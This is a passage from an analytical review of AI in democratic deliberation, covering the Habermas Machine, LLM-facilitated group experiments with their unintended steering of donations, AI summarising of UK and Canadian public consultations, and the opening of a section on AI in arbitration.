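He makes the same complaint about the system's idea of fairness, which he calls utilitarian. That label fits a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine. The predecessor could add up predicted approval scores, while the Schulze method used by the Habermas Machine takes only rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and rewards those who exaggerate. But the critic's underlying complaint applies to both systems,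 since each takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that fits them.

The developers see advantages in privacy because people may be more honest when nobody is watching, and a confident speaker can't dominate. They also acknowledge in the 2026 paper that participants lose the chance to build trust and empathy, without which a policy may be harder to carry out. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. A town could let residents talk first and use the system only to draft the text.

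In Palomo Hernández's convincing account, Habermas expects people to enter a discussion open to agreement, because otherwise they would only be trying to impose their will. This doesn't mean the discussion ought to end in agreement. Habermas himself has called consensus "unattainable" and thinks any result should remain open to challenge. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also starts from Habermas's theory and questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

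The 2026 paper gives "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" as a possible output and describes the statements as proposals that people can reject, so Palomo Hernández goes too far when he says that the design leaves no room for a group to conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. A better criticism is that the training makes statements of disagreement less likely. If people rank statements by how much they agree with them, a vague sentence that everyone can accept may rank above an accurate description of their disagreement. The study doesn't report how often the system wrote that a group remained divided.

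Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the criticism to citizens' assemblies in general. They argue that such technology depoliticises assemblies by treating a conflict of interests as a technical problem of cost, speed or numbers, and that it bypasses the organisations through which people usually fight these conflicts, such as parties, trade unions and social movements. In the high street example, the shopkeepers might do better to form an association and lobby the council than to each write a 65-word statement.

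The developers reply that parties and elections don't deal with every issue, and that governments often lack information about what people think. They want the system to be part of a larger process. Both sides could be right, because a council can read a group statement and also meet the shopkeepers' association. The danger is that the council uses the statement as a reason not to hold the meeting. An assembly with human facilitators could provide the same excuse, and Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms also apply to such assemblies. He thinks AI makes the problems worse, but he bases his article on DeepMind's publications, not on observing the system in use.

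### What would have to change before real use

When he wrote, DeepMind had not released the system to the public and had used it only in its own experiments. The developers' 2026 paper treats deployment as an open problem and mentions security, the privacy of people's opinions, and whether participants would act in good faith if a real decision depended on the result. The system relies on people writing what they think. A shopkeeper who could live with weekend closures might write that any closure would ruin him, hoping to shift the drafts in his favor.

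The system also doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. The pre-vetted background material that Tessler and colleagues suggest might reduce that risk.

With a thousand participants, a system that maximises endorsement might produce a short, bland statement, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented an opinion. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the text at every level.

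This would make errors easier to find, but it could disadvantage small minorities. If 100 of the thousand residents use wheelchairs and organisers spread them evenly, there is one at each table. Under majority rule, the others at each table could outvote that person, and nothing passed to the next level would show that 100 people had made the same point. Seating some of them together would help, but the seating plan would then affect the result.

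The developers think neighbourhood associations, school boards and universities may be the most practical places to start. They ask who should be responsible for training and deploying such a system but don't answer. Proposals for giving an assembly control over its mediator are attempts to answer it.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes automating more of the process by delegating deliberation to AI representatives. It points out that AI mediators save the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In the Habermas Machine, people write their own opinions and do the final ranking themselves. If a representative did both for the shopkeepers, the council might close the street before they had seen their "common position".

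## A facilitator that shifted charity donations

The people who used the Habermas Machine never spoke to each other, but Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put an AI facilitator into live group conversations. The facilitator didn't make the groups agree significantly more, but it seems to have changed which charities they donated to.

### Nine charities, five minutes

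In November 2025 the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited people online and put them into groups of three. In each of three rounds, everyone saw three of nine charities, such as WildAid, Sudan Humanitarian Aid and the Global Fund for Women, and privately divided a budget between them. The group then discussed the split by text chat for five minutes, using animal names such as Bear and Swan, and each person privately divided the budget again. The average of the three final answers counted as the group's decision. The researchers donated $7,200 based on these decisions, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

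The two studies had 879 participants. One study, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared three small, fast models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each model facilitated one round and was given a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split.

The other study, with 675 people in 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. A summarising facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out common ground. A troubleshooting facilitator looked for six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason, and responded with a question or a nudge. The instructions described both as neutral. They told the summarising facilitator not to suggest amounts, and the troubleshooting one that it did not "lead, persuade, or introduce ideas".

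The table shows average results per round from the study of facilitation styles. Inequality is the variance in how many messages each of the three members sent.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in agreement (100-point scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
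| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither facilitator had a statistically significant effect on agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because at least half the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

### Did people feel included?

Participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared most about how the donations were decided. Many liked the recaps or the questions, and nearly 200 comments praised the facilitators for including everyone. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. The troubleshooting facilitator had even looked for quiet members and decided 251 times to invite one to speak, though it didn't act on every decision.

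The illusion may be smaller than the phrase suggests. Some people gave inclusion as a reason for liking a facilitator, but when participants rated each round just after it ended, they generally felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. The paper also reports greater trust in the process with a facilitator, but its questionnaire had no question about trust.

Counting messages is also a crude way to measure inclusion. Someone who writes twice can have a lot of influence if the facilitator repeats what they wrote, and would be right to feel included despite the low count.

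Popularity is a poor guide to a facilitator's effectiveness. In the study of models, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, nearly six times as many as the three participants combined, while Claude wrote 226. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini, although agreement rose by only 17 points in its groups, compared with 28 in Claude's.

### How a recap can move money

A fall of 5.5 points is about a sixth of the 33% that each of three charities would get in an equal split. In dollars, the effect was small. If every group had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have reduced the Global Fund for Women's share of the $6,281 donated in the study of styles by about $65. The fund still received $838 across both studies, the fourth-highest total among the nine charities.

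Parisi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the transcripts and noticed that facilitators often restated splits that participants had proposed, including extreme ones. A repeated number can become an anchor, a starting point from which people make only small adjustments. It may also look more official when the facilitator repeats it.

One of Gemini's discussions shows how this might work. Bear wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Alligator had split everything between the animal charities but was happy to change. Gemini wrote Alligator's split as 50/50/0 and mentioned it in five messages in under 90 seconds, asking the members one by one whether they were comfortable with it. They all agreed, so the orphans got nothing. However, the group might well have reached the same split without Gemini. Bear had offered early on to raise both animal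 charities to 50%, and Gemini twice asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans.

GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion and offered three ready-made splits before anyone had stated a preference. It also misread Swan, who wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% each for children and Sudan, but typed "40-40-20" in a different order from the one GPT-5 mini assumed. Swan then added "20 for rainforest", but the facilitator's last proposal still counted Swan as wanting 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. It announced an average of 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for Sudan. With Swan's real preferences, the average would have been 14% for the rainforest and 52% for Sudan. Time ran out seconds later, before anyone in the chat had corrected the error.

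Anchoring doesn't fully explain the result for the Global Fund for Women. Suppose three people want to give a charity 40%, 35% and 5%. If the facilitator keeps repeating the 5%, the charity will probably get less. In a group that starts at 5%, 10% and 40%, repeating the 40% would help it. Over many groups these effects would cancel out unless the extreme proposals for that charity were mostly low, or the facilitators repeated the low ones more often. Parisi and colleagues found larger shifts for charities that people disagreed about more, which fits their explanation, but they didn't count which proposals the facilitators repeated.

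The study also describes the summarising facilitator as especially prone to restating proposals, but the troubleshooting one had the larger effect. It mostly stepped in when people agreed too quickly or gave no reasons. Perhaps asking for reasons reduced support for a charity with an abstract purpose. The study described the Global Fund for Women as investing in women-led organisations, and the Sudanese charity as providing food, medication and water. One participant in a group without a facilitator complained that "the women one is too vague for me". If this explanation is right, the facilitator made people think harder about what their money would buy. Some people would call that better deliberation, but it would still be steering because the system caused the shift.

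### How strong is the evidence?

Parisi and colleagues designed their study to test agreement, and they describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators give eighteen comparisons, and about one of these would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Chance would produce results as strong as those for the Global Fund for Women less than 0.1% of the time, and those results would remain significant even after a strict correction for eighteen tests.

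A bigger problem is that people in the same group influence each other. Each charity came up once per group, so about 75 groups, or 225 people, discussed it under each condition. If three people talk until they agree and then submit the same split, they provide one piece of evidence, not three. The researchers used a test that assumes independent observations but don't specify whether they counted people or groups. If they counted people, and members of each group gave identical answers, the margin of error should be about 1.7 times as large. A result that only just reached the 0.001 level would then have a p-value of about 0.06, which most researchers wouldn't call significant.

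Both facilitators shifted donations to the women's charity in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers compared both with the same unfacilitated groups. If those groups happened to include more supporters of women's charities, both facilitators would appear to have reduced donations to the charity. The researchers had the data to reduce this problem by comparing how much people changed their minds during the discussion.

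The paper also reports that Gemini increased donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare in the study of models. This result deserves much less weight because that study had no unfacilitated groups, so its only possible human baseline came from different people in the other study.

Neither study had a human facilitator. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) found in an experiment within a real decision-making process that human moderators significantly influenced participants by expressing views, even in a constrained way. Those moderators took a side, while Parisi's facilitators were instructed not to. A person who recaps and asks questions might also shift donations by a few points without meaning to, but these experiments did not test that.

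It is therefore reasonable to believe that a facilitator can steer a group unintentionally, but it is too early to rely on the 5.5-point figure or to assume that these models disfavour women's charities. A repeat of the study that named the charity in advance and analysed whole groups would settle much of this. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used whole groups for its main analysis on the same experimental platform, so the method is practical.

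Their experiment also suggests that steering could be harder to spot if the AI talks to people before the meeting. In 391 groups of three, some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views on a policy. An AI judge rated the discussions that followed as somewhat better. The judge used the same model as the chatbot, but people checked a sample of its scores. Participants who had used the chatbot changed their opinions mainly after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion. The rest of the group doesn't see a private conversation, so they can't object if a question was leading.

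### When there is a right answer

There is no correct way to divide money between charities for orphans and for oceans, so it is hard to judge whether a facilitator's influence is good or bad. Other experiments use a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which each group member has only some of the facts and the group must combine them to reliably find the best option.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a puzzle to 1,475 people in 281 groups. In each group, five members had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured a city called Eldoron, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a one-time reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Neither kind of facilitator knew anything about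 the cities.

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI's groups and 39% of the unaided ones. GPT-4o named a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, for instance to point out that the group hadn't heard from that person. Some participants found this useful and others felt singled out.

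Parisi and colleagues found almost the reverse. Measurably more people took part, but participants didn't feel they had contributed more. An organiser who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement.

But it didn't lead to better decisions. Of the groups with the AI facilitator, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences were not significant. If groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have picked Eldoron. They had often heard enough to make the best choice but still preferred the city they had liked at the start.

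A newer experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose between candidates for a faculty job. In some groups, an AI that didn't know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, nudged quiet members and argued against a choice when the group agreed too fast. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with the AI and 32.6% of those without it.

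Two differences may explain the contrast with Alsobay's experiment. Córdova's participants each started with information that favoured a different candidate, so there was no shared favourite to overcome. Córdova's AI also challenged early agreement, while Alsobay's mainly collected facts and kept score. The improvement may look larger than it was. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the AI made unanimous votes more common, so some groups may have just gained a third vote for a candidate two members would have chosen anyway.

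Even so, this experiment shows that a facilitator's influence can be useful. The AI changed what groups decided, so it was steering them in the same sense as in the case of the lost donations. We can call the change an improvement only because the researchers had decided in advance who the best candidate was, and a council dividing a grants budget has no such answer to check against.

### Speaking for a junior colleague

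Many real committees, unlike these groups, include people of unequal rank. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one.

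Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The designers hoped that juniors would feel safer if nobody could tell that the dissent came from them.

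Juniors instead felt less psychologically safe, meaning less free to disagree, when the AI passed on their views. They rated their safety at 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI. They also felt less influential and more excluded. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors watched the group dismiss their arguments and couldn't defend them without revealing whose they were. When the AI only made its own counterarguments, juniors felt about as safe as without it and were more satisfied, perhaps because they were no longer the only ones disagreeing.

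About 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted, whether or not there was an AI. Only twelve juniors used each version of the system, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But the seniors' comments suggest why an AI might steer one group and not another. They could easily dismiss an AI that argued with them. Parisi's facilitators instead summed up, asked for reasons and checked whether everyone agreed, as someone chairing a meeting would. People don't usually treat a chair's recap as an opinion they can reject.

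One participant wondered, if the AI changed the decision, "is that my responsibility or its responsibility?" A related position paper, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026), argues that AI should prompt groups to reflect and shouldn't replace the organisation's own responsibility. A company whose juniors are afraid to speak has a problem with its seniors, and an anonymous channel could give the company an excuse not to deal with them.

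### Who is responsible for a shift nobody noticed?

Suppose a city uses the same AI facilitator at 150 neighbourhood meetings that distribute small grants, and a women's refuge ends up with a sixth less than it would have received without the facilitator. Nobody wanted this, and nothing looked wrong at any of the meetings. Residents at one meeting can't notice a five-point average shift, which shows up only when someone compares many meetings with and without the facilitator.

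The residents chose their own splits and could read everything the facilitator wrote. They can give sincere reasons for their choices, so each decision seems to be theirs. There is also no clear attributability gap in Zeiser's sense, because the facilitator doesn't obviously express values of its own by repeating a neighbour's proposal. But if the refuge asks why it lost money across the city, the residents can explain only their own meetings, and nobody who took part can answer for the overall pattern.

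Blame depends on what people could have known. Parisi and colleagues told their facilitators to be neutral, looked for side effects and published what they found, so it would be unfair to blame them for the Global Fund for Women's $65. This comes close to the kind of case Königs challenged believers in responsibility gaps to find, where no one is to blame. A city that buys a similar facilitator now has less of an excuse, because it can know that neutral instructions and satisfied participants don't rule out steering. Even if it meant well, it would be careless never to check for steering.

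The developer shares responsibility for how the model tends to summarise and question people. The city, as deployer, chooses the instructions, the length of the meetings and whether to use a facilitator. It is also the only party likely to have the records of all 150 meetings, so it is best placed to look for a pattern and should be the one to answer the refuge. On Kiener's view, the city would owe that answer even if it were not at fault, provided it had a duty to keep the process fair.

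Human facilitators wouldn't remove the problem, as Spada and Vreeland's moderators show. But if thirty people ran the meetings, some of their tendencies would cancel out, whereas a single model could have the same tendency in every meeting. Once the city found that tendency, it could correct it everywhere by changing one instruction. To look for it, the city could run a random selection of the meetings without the facilitator and compare the grants, although a single citizens' assembly may have too few groups for such a comparison. Without a comparison, the refuge would have no way of knowing that there was anything to ask about.

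## Public consultations summarised by AI in Britain and Canada

People who respond to a public consultation rarely find out how officials sorted their comments, whereas people at a meeting can read what an AI facilitator writes to them. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Ministers could not read them all, so they rely on summaries. British officials now use AI to find the main themes and count them. In Canada, a ministry also used AI to help write the summary of its consultation on AI policy.

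### How Consult sorts comments

The Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult for this work. Suppose a transport department wants to replace printed bus timetables with an app, and 1,000 people comment. Consult would process the comments in five steps:

1. A language model labels each comment as for or against the proposal.
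2. The model lists the themes it finds in batches of comments, merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally.
3. Officials who know the policy add, edit or remove themes.
4. The model goes through every comment again and assigns the themes that fit, with a reason for each choice.
5. Officials use a dashboard to see how common each theme is and to read the original comments.

Officials used to do this by hand or pay contractors, and for very large consultations they sometimes analysed only a sample. Consult processes every comment, but in the fourth step it can assign only themes from the approved list. Suppose fifty people write that they couldn't use the app because their villages have no phone signal. If the list includes "dislike of technology" but nothing about signal, the model may file their comments under the wrong theme or under none.

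### Testing the sorting

The Incubator for AI uses the F1 score to compare the themes Consult assigns to each comment with those a human reviewer assigns. The score combines precision, which is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose, and recall, which is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a reviewer assigns "cost" and "accessibility" to a comment and Consult assigns only "cost", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A consultation's score is the average over its comments, and 1 means a perfect match. Because the reviewer may be wrong, the evaluators also compare reviewers with each other where they can.

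| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | – |
| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The Scottish trial was Consult's first on a live consultation. It covered more than 2,000 responses about treatments such as lip fillers, and officials also read every response, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

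The water review, an independent commission on the industry in England and Wales, received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores are fairer because they compare Consult with one group at a time.

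A subtler problem with the benefits trial is that its 125 reviewers saw Consult's themes already ticked and changed any they disagreed with, typically spending 19 seconds on each comment. A reviewer is therefore likely to agree more with Consult than with another reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each keep Consult's answers on 80% of comments and choose independently which ones to change. They will both keep its answer on only 64% of comments, and will seldom make identical changes to the rest.

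Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of comments, and pairs of reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. The two figures come from different rounds of the trial, and policy experts gave feedback on the list of themes between those rounds. The trial therefore shows that reviewers found most of Consult's sorting acceptable, but not that Consult sorts comments more reliably than they do.

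The Incubator for AI also tested Consult on comments sent through a campaign website, where one question asked how losing a disability benefit would affect the person's life. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per comment, it scored 0.86. The score depends on much more than the tool, and it may have nearly doubled because the themes improved or because the second set of reviewers made fewer changes.

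The government said in May 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Officials would still review the themes and could check the sorting on the dashboard. By July 2026 more teams wanted Consult than the government could supply, so it opened a waiting list ahead of a full rollout across government in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026).

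### A second tool and a stricter test

The Department for Transport developed its own Consultation Analysis Tool, CAT, with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. The department runs about 55 consultations a year, and officials used to spend months on a large one (Horton, 2026, *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*). CAT uses Google's Gemini models and follows roughly the same steps as Consult. It goes through the comments several times, in a different order each time, and assigns a theme to a comment only if most of the models agree. It also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that could matter for policy, as the missing phone signal might.

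The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test in which human analysts and CAT analysed the same comments separately. CAT found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that the analysts found. About half of CAT's themes matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been real points that the analysts missed or thought minor, and the model may have invented others.

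When CAT sorted comments into human-written themes, it scored an F1 of 0.75. In live use, where reviewers corrected CAT's work instead of starting from scratch, it scored 0.93. The department acknowledges that seeing the tool's answers first may have influenced the reviewers. The two tests also used mostly different questions, so we can't attribute the whole gap to that influence, but 0.75 is the better guide to how CAT performs alone.

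Before CAT sorts the comments, officials read a random sample to look for missing themes. The department's method for choosing the sample size is designed to let officials be about 95% confident that they have missed no main theme. This check catches common views much more reliably than rare ones. A sample of 200 comments will almost certainly include a view that 5% of people hold. If only one person in 1,000 holds it, the sample has an 82% chance of missing it.

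Rare views therefore depend heavily on CAT's list of golden insights. In the live trials, CAT had already found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists. But reviewers could add only insights they came across, so the 90% excludes rare points that both CAT and the reviewers missed.

The department also tested whether CAT was less accurate for some groups. It looked at education, language and the characteristics protected by British equality law, such as age, disability and ethnicity. Analysts calculated an F1 score for each of 3,612 answers to three questions and checked whether the writer's characteristics predicted it. These characteristics explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. CAT was more accurate for people from Asian and mixed ethnic backgrounds than for white people, by less than three percentage points. It was slightly less accurate for people whose first language wasn't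 English, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is reassuring about the people the department tested, who were recruited through an online research platform. Only eleven were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few in either group to analyse. A consultation on bus timetables would probably attract many more of both. The test also covered only the sorting, so CAT could still be worse at identifying themes that particular groups raise.

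The Incubator for AI ran a similar test on Consult in the benefits trial. The average F1 was 0.819 for people with a disability or health condition and 0.815 for people without one. Reviewers marked 4.4% of comments from each group as "none of the above", meaning that the comment made a point outside the list of themes.

### What an average can hide

Tests like these compare groups of people, but a tool can also missort the comments that express a particular view. Suppose Consult correctly sorts all 1,000 comments about the bus app except the fifty about phone signal. It is right 95% of the time, better than either tool's overall score in any of these trials, but it gets all fifty of those comments wrong. If the people who wrote them are a typical mix of ages and backgrounds, a test by protected characteristics will not detect the problem.

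A second tool that misfiled 100 comments at random would be right only 90% of the time, but it would put about 45 of the 50 comments about signal under the right theme. The minister would be better off with this tool, although anyone choosing by average score would buy the first.

The benefits evaluation also checked whether reviewers' changes altered the order of the most common themes. Themes moved by half a place on average, which suggests that officials would have drawn similar conclusions either way. However, the evaluators left out themes that fewer than 5% of comments mentioned, because a few changes can move a rare theme many places.

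Reviewers also marked "none of the above" for 4.5% of comments in the second round. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that no common theme was missing, but about 3,200 comments still made a point outside the list of themes.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) directly tests how well written summaries, rather than lists of themes, represent minority views. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and 4,500 sets of human ratings of AI-written summaries. The researchers used the ratings to train an automatic judge that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an opinion. They then compared 18 models.

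The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were less representative of the people who said yes than of the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions, they found average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04, though not for every model. Groups picked at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the gaps.

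These gaps are small, and the judge's scores agree only moderately with human ratings. Some omissions are also reasonable. A summary for policymakers can safely leave out the unusual opinion of someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. Another person felt in the minority but wrote only that more data was needed on tariffs. The finding matters more because the models were so consistent that a government couldn't solve the problem just by switching between them.

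### Canada's summary of what people think about AI

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry responsible for Canada's AI strategy, received submissions from over 11,300 respondents. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) calls the consultation the largest in the ministry's history. Several language models sorted the answers, with human review at several stages. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* reports that the ministry also took some of the summary's wording directly from the AI's output, and criticises the method as a poor way to build public trust in AI.

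The ministry also commissioned 32 reports from a task force of experts. Geist (2026) argues that the experts disagreed about how quickly and broadly to regulate AI, and that the government's summary largely omits this disagreement.

Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, checked how well the ministry's summary reflected the public's submissions on two topics, education and public trust. He used 5,253 records from 2,861 people, most of whom wrote about both topics. The ministry summarised each topic in six sentences.

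*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026), an April preprint, measures coverage with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The coverage score of submission i is its similarity to the closest summary sentence, c(i) = max cos(e_i, s_j), where e_i is the submission's list and s_j is the list for summary sentence j. The similarity measure, cos, reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. If a teacher's submission scores 0.31, 0.28, 0.35, 0.22, 0.30 and 0.26 against six summary sentences, its coverage is 0.35. Average coverage was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust.

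### What changed between versions of the audit

In the later version of the paper, Mahajan compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length and found that the summaries had higher average coverage of the submissions. Whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. In April, Mahajan had reported that both summaries covered the submissions worse than six submissions picked at random. The results probably differ because the April comparison used whole submissions, which can be much longer than a summary sentence and touch on more subjects.

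The preprint also described 17% of the education submissions and 15% of those on trust as "effectively excluded". Mahajan counted a submission as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of scores fall below that line however good the summary is, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how many people the ministry overlooked.

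In both versions, coverage was lowest around two views critical of technology. In the April version, 79% of the 173 submissions criticising educational technology fell below the line, as did 88% of the 193 expressing distrust of technology and its oversight. None of the 335 submissions about skills for work did. The later version also showed that summaries made of sentences from the submissions could improve coverage, including for the worst-covered submissions, without being longer.

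A low score doesn't prove that the summary left a view out. Mahajan gives the example of turning "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The second phrase is much milder, but a teacher might accept it as a fair summary. The official summary on trust had a sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation, yet most of the distrustful submissions scored badly. Someone would have to read them to find out whether they made points that this sentence missed or just made the same point more angrily.

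The choice of embedding model matters too. In April, Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, whose results matched the first model's on whether a submission fell below the line for 86% to 91% of submissions. Since only about 16% of submissions fall below it, chance alone would produce about 73% agreement. The same groups were poorly covered under all three models, so the audit is more reliable about groups than about any one person's submission. The audit also excluded about 150 records in French, a significant gap in a study of who gets heard in Canada.

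The audit also cannot show that AI caused the low coverage, because people reviewed the models' work, helped write the summary, and may have softened the criticism themselves. If the ministry kept the models' first drafts, comparing them with the official text could settle this.

### Who answers for a missing view?

Suppose the minister replaces the printed timetables and fifty villagers ask why she ignored them. The Department for Transport's evaluation of CAT has one sentence on this: "The human decision-maker remains accountable for any policy decisions that follow a consultation." She is therefore accountable for the policy, but she can't explain why the villagers' point was missing from her summary. She is in the same position as the councillors who never learned about the neighbour's illness.

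British public bodies publish transparency records for some of their algorithmic tools, in a standard format that covers who is responsible for a tool and how people check it. DSIT's *Consult*, published in May 2025, names the director of the Incubator for AI as the senior responsible owner. Civil servants must review Consult's output and can edit it. There is no appeals process because, according to the record, "No decisions are made by the tool". People must take complaints to the department that ran the consultation.

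Consult assigns comments to themes and doesn't decide policy, but the themes it chose may have determined what the minister heard from the villagers. They need someone in the transport department who can look up their comments, see that Consult filed them under "dislike of technology", and correct the summary. That doesn't require a right to appeal to the Incubator against a bus policy.

Who deserves blame depends on where the point got lost. If the list had no theme for phone signal, the officials who approved it are the best people to explain why. If the list had the theme but the model misfiled the comments, the Incubator's director should answer for the tool's accuracy, and the department for how much of the sorting it checked. The Department for Transport treats a formal check of CAT's sorting as optional. An official who skips the check to save time takes a risk on behalf of people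 whose comments might never be read by a person.

DSIT also answered "No" to the record's question about external suppliers, although Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. This may be because the department's own staff built the tool, but someone looking for all the organisations that influence it would have to read down to the technical details.

The villagers might also go to court. English courts expect public bodies to consider consultation responses conscientiously, and DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about ensuring that responses are "appropriately read and considered" when AI is used. But to bring a good case, they would first have to find out what happened to their comments.

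### Can participants find out?

A published summary seldom gives respondents enough information to know how their answers were handled. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* said that an AI tool had helped with the analysis and that reviewers had checked it. If someone who had written about sewage on her local beach didn't find that subject in the 81-page final summary, she couldn't tell whether hardly anyone else had raised it, officials had thought it unimportant, or the AI tool, Consult, had misfiled it.

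Reading the other submissions would help. When a member of parliament asked about publishing them, a minister replied that this was up to the commission, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. The commission's team also reviewed submissions from "stakeholders" in detail by hand. This was sensible because technical submissions may be long and complicated, but it gave those contributors a second chance to be heard if Consult missed their point.

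Canada did better in this respect. The ministry released the submissions under an open licence, which made Mahajan's audit possible. He has also published software that a government could use to show participants whether a summary reflects what they wrote. His results depend heavily on the measure, so it would be better to treat a low score as a reason for someone to reread the submission than as proof of a mistake.

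Britain could offer something simpler. Consult already records which themes it assigns to each comment and why, so a department could send that information to everyone who left an email address and let them object. Greater Cambridge's planning service similarly lets people amend the AI's summary of their comment. Officials would have to read the objections, and an organised campaign could send thousands. But the villagers could correct the mistake before the minister decided, even if the tool's average score was excellent. They would still need to read the final summary to see whether officials had kept their point.

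## Arbitration: an award annulled in Québec and an AI arbitrator offered by an institution

Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit. Both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling, called an award. They can usually choose the arbitrator, and often pick someone who knows their industry or can hear the case soon. In return, they give up most of their rights of appeal. In many countries a court will enforce an award even if the arbitrator got the law wrong, and can annul it only on narrow grounds, such as bias or a serious breach of the agreed procedure.

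This bargain makes sense only if the chosen person makes the decision. If a homeowner and a builder pick a retired engineer, who hears them for a day and then has her nephew write the award, they would be bound by a ruling from someone they never met and could not appeal it. Lawyers call the rule that forbids this "non-delegation", and a court in Québec has now applied it to an arbitrator who used AI.

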